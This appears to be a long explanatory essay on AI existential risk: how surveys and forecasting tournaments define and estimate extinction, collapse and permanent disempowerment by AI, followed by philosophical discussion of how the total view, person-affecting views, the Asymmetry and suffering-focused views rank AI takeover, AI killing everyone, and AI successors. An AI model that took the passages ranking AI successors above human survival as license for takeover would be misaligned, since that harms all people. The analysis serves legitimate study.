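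The median doubled from 2023 to 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few more people choose 10. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, depending on the version of the question. In 2024 the share was 51 per cent across all versions. The increase is small at most, and different people answered each time.

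### Forecasts that separate deaths from loss of power

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, separated extinction from lesser disasters. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-range questions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and its definition of extinction included a fall in population to below 5,000.

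The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. The institute's announcement featured larger figures, 20 per cent for catastrophe and 6 per cent for extinction, which were the experts' medians for all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics.

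The organisers hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that they still disagreed in most risk categories. The institute's later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their records so far therefore give little reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction.

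In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. This time it asked about an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people were alive. The concerned group's final median forecast was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. A world in which AI permanently ruled eight billion prosperous people would not have counted, although it could easily be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

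The groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported wellbeing. The concerned group gave a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. Both the outcome and the deadline had changed, so the sceptics' answer does not show that they thought nearly all the danger of extinction lay after 2100. They may have expected a miserable or shrunken population instead.

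### Estimates based on lost value

In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten. This estimate covers all three of his classes of existential catastrophe, including a permanent dystopia under AI rule. It excludes a dystopia under a human dictator whose AI systems work as intended, because those systems are aligned. Ord's estimate and Carlsmith's figure for permanent disempowerment by 2070 are each one person's judgement.

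*Existential risk from AI survey results*, from 2021, used a similarly broad outcome. People working on long-term AI risk estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median estimate was 30 per cent. A commenter observed that people are likely to give especially high answers when asked about falling short of the maximum, since humanity is unlikely to arrange the future perfectly. The word "drastically" excludes small shortfalls, but a respondent who thinks the best possible future is vastly better than an ordinary good one may still give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

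### More recent polls

In late 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors gave 60 to 80 per cent, while others considered the risk low or declined to give a number. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI "catastrophe" this century. "Catastrophe" could include a disaster from which civilisation recovers.

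Some individuals have estimated the chance of extinction alone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Both spoke in a series of interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and acknowledged that the group was not representative.

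In the table, "unclear" means that respondents had to decide for themselves whether the outcome counted. Figures from before 2025 are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

| Source and date of answers | Deadline | Extinction | Permanent collapse | Permanent disempowerment by AI | Permanent human dictatorship | Median, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | About 100 years | Yes | Yes | Yes, if most potential is lost | No | 10% (one person) |
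| *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021 | None | If the future loses drastic value | Same condition | Same condition | No | 30% |
| Tournament, extinction, 2022 | 2100 | Yes | No | No | No | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, catastrophe, 2022 | 2100 | Yes | If over a tenth of people die within five years | Same condition | Same condition | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
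| Concerned and sceptical groups, 2023 | 2100 | Yes | Yes | Only with such a collapse | Only with such a collapse | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| The same groups, 2023 | 1,000 years | Yes | If population falls greatly or wellbeing is very low | Same condition | Same condition | Concerned 40%, sceptics 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | None | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI Impacts' successor survey, December 2024 | None | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
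| Hubinger, September 2026 | 10 years | Yes | No | No | No | Over 10% (one person) |
| Svenska Dagbladet, 2026 | 2050 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Individual answers up to 80% |

### One person's answers to different questions

Suppose that someone assigns the following invented probabilities to what AI will do, and that no two of the outcomes can happen together:

- AI kills everyone by 2100: 2 per cent.
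- AI causes a permanent collapse by 2100, leaving fewer than a million people alive: 1 per cent.
- AI takes over by 2100 without many deaths and permanently rules a large, prosperous population: 4 per cent.
- A few humans use AI to take permanent control by 2100, also without many deaths: 3 per cent.
- AI causes a disaster by 2100 that quickly kills a fifth of humanity, but civilisation recovers: 5 per cent.
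- AI kills everyone after 2100: 2 per cent.
- AI takes over permanently after 2100 and keeps a large population alive: 3 per cent.

This person gives the remaining 80 per cent to futures with none of these outcomes. She would answer 2 per cent to the tournament's question about extinction and 3 per cent to the question about 2100 that the institute put to the concerned and sceptical groups. She would put the chance of a catastrophe, as the tournament defines it, at 8 per cent, because that definition includes the disaster from which civilisation recovers but not the bloodless takeovers.

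She would answer 11 per cent to AI Impacts' general question, adding together the chances of the two extinctions and the two AI takeovers. If she decided that the collapse and the human dictatorship were similarly severe, she would answer 15. If asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe at any time, she might also say 15. But if she thought that prosperous people under AI rule could still have most of what matters, she would leave out both AI takeovers and say 8. Anyone who saw her answers of 2 and 15 per cent attributed to two people would think those people disagreed sharply.

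### What the differences between figures can show

If one person's estimates are consistent, their probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability of extinction or disempowerment by the same date, and they can't rate an outcome as more likely by 2050 than by 2100. But subtracting the tournament experts' 3 per cent for extinction from the surveyed researchers' 5 per cent doesn't give a 2 per cent chance of disempowerment, because the two figures come from different samples, dates and deadlines.

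Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for either outcome does not give the median for disempowerment without extinction, even when both come from the same group. Suppose three people give extinction chances of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and chances of disempowerment without extinction of 10, 0 and 1 per cent. The medians are 5 and 1 per cent. Their totals for either outcome are 11, 5 and 11 per cent, with a median of 11, so the subtraction gives 6 per cent instead of 1. Means can be subtracted in this way, which is one reason for surveys to publish them as well.

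Wording can change answers in illogical ways. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcomes. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice that for the general question, although a catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also one caused by AI advances and so should be no more likely. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. A version limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5 per cent, the same as the version with no deadline.

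The form of the answer can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median was a few per cent. When it asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was far below one in a million. Many of these people evidently had no settled probability in mind, so when two polls of the public give different results, the difference may be due more to the polls themselves than to opinion.

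Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some questions asked respondents to suppose that machines better than humans at every task already existed. If such machines have an even chance of ever existing, an answer of 10 per cent on that assumption implies only a 5 per cent risk from them. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that four differently worded questions produced similar medians. This is good evidence that no single phrase created the result, but all four questions mentioned extinction, so it doesn't show what researchers would have said unprompted. Portfolio notes that in a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers,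 only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, though others may still consider the risk substantial.

Answers from different groups can be hard to compare even when the question is nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The audience had chosen to attend, and the altered question included the word "unimpeded", so the gap from the researchers' 16.2 per cent doesn't measure how far opinion had moved since 2023. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models and obtained a median of 10 per cent. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but Kauk doubts that they are independent judgements, because 18 per cent of the models' explanations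 referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and published polls were probably in their training data.

Some published percentages are predictions of how many experts will hold a view, rather than probabilities of the event itself. In a survey for its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still have expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

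A low forecast may also depend on precautions not yet taken. A commenter on Hanania's post suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or seriously restrict dangerous AI. If someone gives a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe because she expects strict regulation, her estimate is not a reason to forgo that regulation. Asking her for the risk both with and without regulation would show how much of her optimism depends on it.

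## The value of future lives

How much a 5 or 10 per cent chance of catastrophe matters depends on what would be lost. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect the very long-run future. Its main argument is that humanity's future could hold an enormous number of good lives, and that an existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of them.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Bostrom's 2013 article quotes the passage, in which Parfit points out that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few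 thousand years old, a fraction of a second if its whole possible history were a day.

With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million deaths. Killing everyone can be so much worse only because it also prevents later generations from existing. The argument therefore assumes that the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of rebuilding, that war would destroy, in expectation, 90 per cent of the future that peace would allow, and the greater difference would be between peace and the smaller war, as most people think.

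### Bostrom's estimates of future lives

Bostrom's most cautious estimate covers only humans on Earth. If a billion people can live here at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. He then extends the estimate to the rest of the reachable universe, first for biological humans and then for emulations, which are computer simulations of human brains.

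| Possible future | Main assumptions | Lives of ordinary length |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans in space | One star in a thousand has a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years | 10³² |
| Digital minds in space | Each star powers computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, for five billion years on average | 10⁵² |

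Bostrom calls these figures lower bounds, but they apply to what could exist and are not forecasts. The figure for digital minds depends on the assumptions that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second and that a computer doing the same work would have experiences.

Ten years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had made a similar calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, estimating how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and estimated that it has 10¹³ stars. Computers around each star could run 10²⁵ emulations at once, so every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. For biological humans, he assumed ten billion people around an average star, or 10²³ in total.

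Bostrom concluded that the value of future lives is a reason to put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay, such as a temporary pause on AI, loses very little. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The biological estimates in the two papers rest on very different assumptions. The earlier estimate assumes ten billion people per star, while the later one assumes a billion people around one star in a thousand, an average of a million per star. Bostrom accepts that such numbers are debatable but argues that changing them by a few powers of ten leaves the total astronomical.

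The argument also needs assumptions about value. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone can accept these assumptions without being a utilitarian. *Astronomical Waste* points out that a person who values relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as well as happiness, will reach much the same result, provided that more of these things is always better.

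### How much depends on digital minds

In the 2013 estimates, digital lives outnumber biological ones by 10²⁰ to one. Almost all of this gap arises because each star supports 10²⁵ emulations but an average of a million biological humans. Even someone who thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that digital minds could exist and have lives worth living would expect 10⁴³ digital lives, still a hundred billion times the biological figure.

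Digital minds would not belong to *Homo sapiens*. An emulation of a person might remember a human childhood and share that person's attachments, so many people would count it as a descendant of humanity. But an argument that counts only good lives gives no reason to prefer emulations to other artificial minds that live equally well. Whether AI successors would be conscious is uncertain, but if they were and lived well, their lives would count in full.

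Anyone who uses the figure of 10⁵² to show how bad human extinction would be has to explain why the AI systems that killed everyone would not create those lives themselves. There may be a good answer, for example that most such systems would have no interest in doing so. But the total number of future lives would then depend almost entirely on what the AI did with the universe rather than on whether humans died out. Someone who counts only biological humans avoids this difficulty by using 10³² or 10¹⁶.

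Even with the smallest figure, 10¹⁶ future lives, slight reductions in risk look valuable. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save at least a hundred million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). Whether people should base decisions on such tiny probabilities of huge gains is a separate dispute.

### Experiments on Parfit's comparison

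Parfit only guessed at what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess on 1,251 members of the British public, 855 of the American public and 196 Oxford students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The researchers replaced Parfit's 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible.

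Participants ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. One version replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. A "utopia" version told them that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future that was better than today in every conceivable way. The students saw only the basic and utopia versions, as did 71 people recruited through effective altruism channels who named existential risk as their most important cause.

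| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who gave the expected ranking. Parfit was right about most people, at least when they see the question without further information. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of the catastrophe and neglect its long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions, in which no human dies immediately, support the claim about victims, though for sterility the difference in the American sample was not statistically significant.

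The utopia version shows that most people care about an excellent long future when they are told it will happen, but not that they value the number of future lives. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, and some may have responded to that. They were also told that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe. This assurance was missing from the basic version. If participants who saw the basic version doubted that civilisation could survive the death of 80 per cent of people, they could agree with Parfit about the value of the future and still choose the first difference.

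Few participants are likely to have imagined a utopia without a prompt. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, or slightly better. When the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale, so these people were not firmly committed to the premise on which Bostrom's calculation depends.

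The American and student samples replicated the British result, but the same researchers ran all three studies, and an independent replication of Parfit's comparison is hard to find. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked the simpler question of whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said it would be bad, compared with 78 per cent of the Americans in the 2019 research. Between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons that American participants endorsed most strongly.

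### Three AI outcomes on the total view

The rival views about future lives disagree most clearly about how to rank three of the five outcomes from advanced AI. In the versions compared here, the first outcome is that AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value. In the second, AI rules permanently over surviving humans, leaving eight billion people at a time with lives worth living, but creates nothing of value elsewhere. In the third, AI kills all humans, and successors who live well then fill the reachable universe.

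The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, so the outcome in which successors live well is by far the best of the three. AI rule comes second because even a billion years of it would contain only about 8 × 10¹⁶ human lives, which is negligible compared with 10⁵². The outcome in which everyone is killed comes last.

Many people will find it appalling to give the top rank to an outcome that begins with eight billion killings. A defender of the total view can say that ranking an outcome highly doesn't make it permissible to bring it about, because people may have rights against being killed that no later benefit overrides. But the defender still has to accept that this outcome is better than one in which the AI lets everyone live on Earth and wastes the rest of the universe.

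### Counting only people alive now

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A person who is never born cannot be worse off, so the 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² missing lives are no loss to anybody. Human extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills the people who exist. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of roughly six billion lives. He thought this loss was in the same broad range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not the only thing that matters.

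He added, however, that if scientists learned to stop ageing, some people alive today might live long enough to share in the settlement of space. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have a much stronger reason to avoid extinction, but also a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives would not benefit from it.

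Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this thought into an analysis confined to people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it increases life expectancy if

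(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, it would fall to one third.

People may not choose the gamble that offers them the most expected years of life. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His later models therefore give less weight to extra years in an already long life, and let developers wait while safety research reduces the risk.

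In the simplest of the waiting models, suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. It is then best to launch after about eight months, because people keep dying in the meantime. The total view favours a much longer delay. If a good future would last a billion years and nothing else threatened it, waiting would remain worthwhile until another year of research reduced the risk by less than one part in a billion. With the same numbers, reaching that point would take about 160 years.

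Bostrom says his analysis excludes future generations and digital minds and supports no particular policy on its own. His slogan is to move quickly towards advanced AI and be ready to slow down just before deployment. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation shows how much the case for caution can weaken if future people are left out. But a person-affecting view doesn't have to maximise expected years of life. Someone who holds such a view might think it wrong to expose billions of people to a large risk of death without their consent, even if doing so would lengthen their lives on average.

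The paper also bears on whether AI rule over surviving humans would be acceptable. Its 97 per cent threshold refers to extinction, but Bostrom suggests that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could plausibly be 100 per cent, because such a system might not kill everyone. That also depends on how long the survivors would live. If a misaligned AI killed half of humanity and gave the survivors no better medicine, average life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 20. The gamble would raise the average only if the AI more than doubled the survivors' remaining years.

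Someone who cares only about people alive now ranks AI rule first and the other two outcomes equal second. But if the AI let humans live out their lives and die childless before the successors took over, the successor outcome would be about as good for them as AI rule.

James Lenman reached a related conclusion without using a person-affecting calculation. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), he argued that since humanity will die out eventually, it is hard to find an impersonal, timeless reason why later would be better than sooner, particularly if the number of people who ever live doesn't matter. The reasons people do have to care about the timing belong to particular generations, who care about their own lives and what comes after them. Parfit's supporters will reject the assumption about numbers, since on the total view the number of happy people does matter.

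### The Asymmetry

A view that gave no weight to people who don't yet exist would have the unwelcome result of allowing someone to create a child who was certain to suffer throughout a short life. Many philosophers therefore accept the Asymmetry. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states it for a choice that affects only people whose existence depends on it. We ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may create people who would certainly have good lives but don't have to. The usual reason is that someone who is created and suffers has a complaint, while someone who is never created has none.

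This seems at first to make extinction desirable. Any long future will contain some people with bad lives, who will have a complaint. If good lives give us no reason to create people, the only way to avoid every complaint is to have no future people. Thomas does not find this argument compelling, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of most future people may not require us to create them, but they can justify creating a population in which a few lives go badly.

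Versions of the Asymmetry also differ over whether we may make existing people worse off to create additional happy people. On what Thomas calls a hard view, this is wrong. On a soft view, the good lives can justify the loss, so either choice is permissible. A hard view gives little support to large sacrifices to prevent extinction, except those that would protect people who exist anyway.

Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and so who is born. Views about future lives also differ on whether it is a benefit to replace one set of future people with a different, happier set. It is not on a narrow view, but it is on a wide view, because the people who exist will have better lives than those who would have existed instead.

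Thomas sketches a theory that is both wide and hard. It compares the welfare of people who exist in both options, then matches as many of the remaining people as possible, and counts anyone left over only if their life is bad. Suppose one future has 100 digital people with a welfare of 5 each, and another has 60 humans with a welfare of 8 each. The total view ranks the digital future higher, by 500 to 480. The wide and hard theory matches 60 of the digital people with the 60 humans and ranks the human future higher, by 480 to 300. The other 40 digital people have good lives, so they make no difference. On this theory, the enormous number of possible digital minds is no reason to create them.

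This theory has odd implications for the three AI outcomes. AI rule is better than everyone being killed, because people now alive survive. But if the successors would live even slightly better on average than humans under AI rule, the theory ranks the successors higher. It matches 8 × 10¹⁶ of them with the future humans, and their gains easily outweigh the deaths of eight billion people. Yet it doesn't require anyone to choose the successors over everyone being killed with no successors, because in that comparison the successors are only additional happy people.

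These answers do not form an ordinary ranking. Successors beat AI rule, and AI rule beats everyone being killed, but successors don't beat everyone being killed. Thomas acknowledges that the Asymmetry leads to this intransitivity, and suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majorities can produce similar patterns. Supporters of the total view see the intransitivity as a serious objection to the Asymmetry. Supporters of the Asymmetry may still prefer intransitivity to a duty to create as many happy beings as possible.

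### Giving priority to preventing suffering

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. In the strictest version, only suffering matters, so the best of the three outcomes is the one in which everyone is killed, at least if they die quickly and the AI creates nothing that can suffer. The outcome in which successors live well might be the worst. If one in a billion of 10⁵² successors were miserable, there would be 10⁴³ miserable lives, far more than the number of humans who could ever live under AI rule on Earth.

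Few people can accept that a flourishing civilisation is worse than a massacre because a tiny fraction of its members are unhappy. A more moderate view gives suffering extra weight but allows happiness to outweigh it. If each bad life is as bad as each good life is good before weighting, and suffering counts ten times as much, a civilisation is better than nothing as long as fewer than about 9 per cent of its lives are bad. If suffering counts a thousand times as much, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Someone with such a moderate view could rank the three outcomes in the same order as the total view, provided that the successors lived well.

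The philosopher David Benatar defends human extinction on different grounds. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. A person who is never born therefore avoids everything bad in life and misses nothing. This implies that it would be better never to start even a blissful life if it contained a single pinprick, and many philosophers think that is reason enough to reject the argument.

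Benatar would like humanity to die out by having no children, not by killing, because people who already exist have an interest in going on living. None of the three AI outcomes is what he wants. If AI kills everyone, nobody new comes into existence, but eight billion people suffer a grave harm. Under AI rule and in the successor outcome, new beings keep coming into existence indefinitely, and his argument applies to conscious machines as much as to humans.

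### Harm to animals

Benatar has also argued that people should stop having children because humans do so much harm to others, including animals. The American philosopher Todd May made a similar point in a 2018 *New York Times* essay, *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*. Humans destroy habitats and raise enormous numbers of animals in miserable conditions for food. May suggested that our extinction might make the world better, but that it would also be a tragedy because things such as art and science would be lost with us. He did not think this obliged people now alive to end their lives.

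The strength of this argument depends on how people treat animals in future. People might give up factory farming, and might one day help wild animals suffering from hunger and disease, which no other species on Earth could plan to do. But it would be complacent to assume that they will, and a civilisation that took factory farming to other planets could multiply the harm.

The argument also supports human extinction only if animals survive us. If an AI killed everyone by using the biosphere for energy or letting its industry boil the oceans, farm animals would stop suffering, but wild animals would die too. May's reasoning therefore does little to make the most commonly feared kind of AI extinction seem less bad, unless wild animals' lives are mostly not worth living, which is a much more contentious claim. Someone who thinks that harm to animals outweighs all the good in human life would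 rank AI rule last if the surviving humans kept farming animals, and would rank the other two outcomes by what the AI did to animals.

| View | Ranking of the three AI outcomes |
|---|---|
| Total view | Successors live well, then AI rule, then everyone is killed |
| Only people alive now count | AI rule first, and the other two tie |
| Thomas's wide and hard version of the Asymmetry | No consistent order |
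| Only suffering counts | Everyone is killed first, and the other two depend on how much suffering they contain |
| Benatar | None is acceptable, since each involves either killing or new lives |
| Harm to animals outweighs human good | AI rule last if farming continues, and the other two depend on what happens to animals |

### Futures worse than extinction

These rankings assume that people under AI rule have lives worth living and that the successors' lives go well, but either assumption could be wrong. An AI might torture humans to extort something from a rival that cared about them, or run its economy on digital workers who suffered constantly. A human dictator might use AI to punish his enemies for longer than a natural human lifespan. Such a future could be worse than one where everyone is killed, on nearly every view that gives weight to wellbeing.

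If the reachable universe could hold Bostrom's 10⁵² good lives, it could presumably hold about as many terrible ones. In 2003 Bostrom called it a "weak assumption" that lives in an advanced civilisation would be worthwhile, because such a civilisation could probably provide the conditions for them. But being able to provide good conditions doesn't mean wanting to, as factory farming shows. His 2013 article acknowledges that some fates may be much worse than death but leaves them aside.

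Whether survival is better than extinction in expectation depends on the odds of good and terrible futures. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and, if humanity survives, there is a 60 per cent chance of a good future worth 1, a 5 per cent chance of a terrible future worth −10, and otherwise a future worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it is slightly better than extinction. If the chance of the terrible future is 7 per cent instead, the expected value is −0.1. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to exclude either result, though someone who thinks terrible futures are extremely unlikely, or no worse than good futures are good, will easily conclude that survival is better.

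Risk aversion can lower the estimated value of survival, because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst possibilities. If she counts the terrible future double, survival with a 5 per cent chance of it is worth 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Preventing extinction preserves the possibility of the worst outcomes, although people usually think of it as the cautious policy.

None of this makes it reasonable to try to cause extinction. An attempt would very probably fail, and it could leave a brutal world more likely to produce the futures it was meant to prevent. In the master's thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work makes lesser global catastrophes less likely.

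There is more agreement about making terrible futures less likely. The total view supports this because such futures subtract from the sum of wellbeing. Suffering-focused views support it directly, and Thomas concludes that a great many versions of the Asymmetry would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. For AI developers, this could mean refusing to build systems that might threaten torture, or taking special care with systems whose goals are close to human values but distorted. An AI indifferent to minds might have little reason to create any, but one with the goal that conscious beings exist, whether or not they suffer, could cause suffering on a vast scale.

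## Reasons for humanity to continue that do not depend on counting lives

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too early, even if humanity does not go extinct. The key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them if humanity survives. On the total view, this matters because of the number of good lives still to come. Other explanations would hold even if adding happy people did not improve the world. Some of these are about humans in particular, which makes AI successors harder to accept as a substitute.

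### Scheffler's doomsday and infertility cases

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012) that much of what people value now depends on people existing in the future. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He published the lectures in 2013 in the book *Death and the Afterlife*.

In Scheffler's doomsday case, you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy Earth thirty days after you die. He expects that most people would be dismayed, even though they won't be there to see it. Few would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and injustice to work out whether the news was good. Many activities would also seem less worth doing. His main example is cancer research. Researchers cheerfully do it now knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure, but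 it would seem less worthwhile in the doomsday case, since a cure may be a long way off and most of its benefits would go to later people. He thinks the same is true of much political activism and many efforts to reform institutions.

Part of the dismay is about loved ones, who would die in the collision. To remove that part, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has to die early, but humans have become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than 25 years ago. James imagined people becoming apathetic even about sex, music and food. Scheffler doesn't insist on those details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them.

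If the conjecture is true, people are less selfish than they seem. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world, nobody would die any sooner, but strangers who would otherwise have been born never would be. If people would find that catastrophic, then in one respect those strangers matter more to them than their own survival does. Scheffler explains, in a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that the disappearance of humanity would threaten people's ability to treat other things as important far more than their own deaths do.

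A sceptic might say that people in the infertile world would fear only growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies by supposing that robots could care for the last generation. Even then, he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

Scheffler also distinguishes what people would feel from what would actually be valuable. Suppose a drug could make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue. Taking it would restore their enthusiasm, but before taking it they would probably not expect it to make their activities worthwhile again. This suggests they think the value of what they do depends on later people actually existing. They could be mistaken, though Scheffler finds that implausible for cancer research and is less sure about history or philosophy. Even without later people, relief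 from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, groups people's reasons for concern under love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. People love humanity and would grieve at its end. They have an interest in living lives of worthwhile activity, which they couldn't do without future generations if Scheffler is right about the infertility case. They value things such as languages and sciences, which only later people can sustain. And they depend on later people for the value of their activities, while later people depend on them for a decent world. In a review of the book, Greaves writes that Scheffler finds the usual, broadly utilitarian account misleading because it presents concern for the future as purely a moral duty, with sympathy as the main motive.

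Scheffler admits that the conjecture is a guess about a world nobody has lived in. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that so much would lose its appeal, because people could still enjoy whatever they valued for its own sake. For example, a violinist might play as happily for the last audience as for any earlier one.

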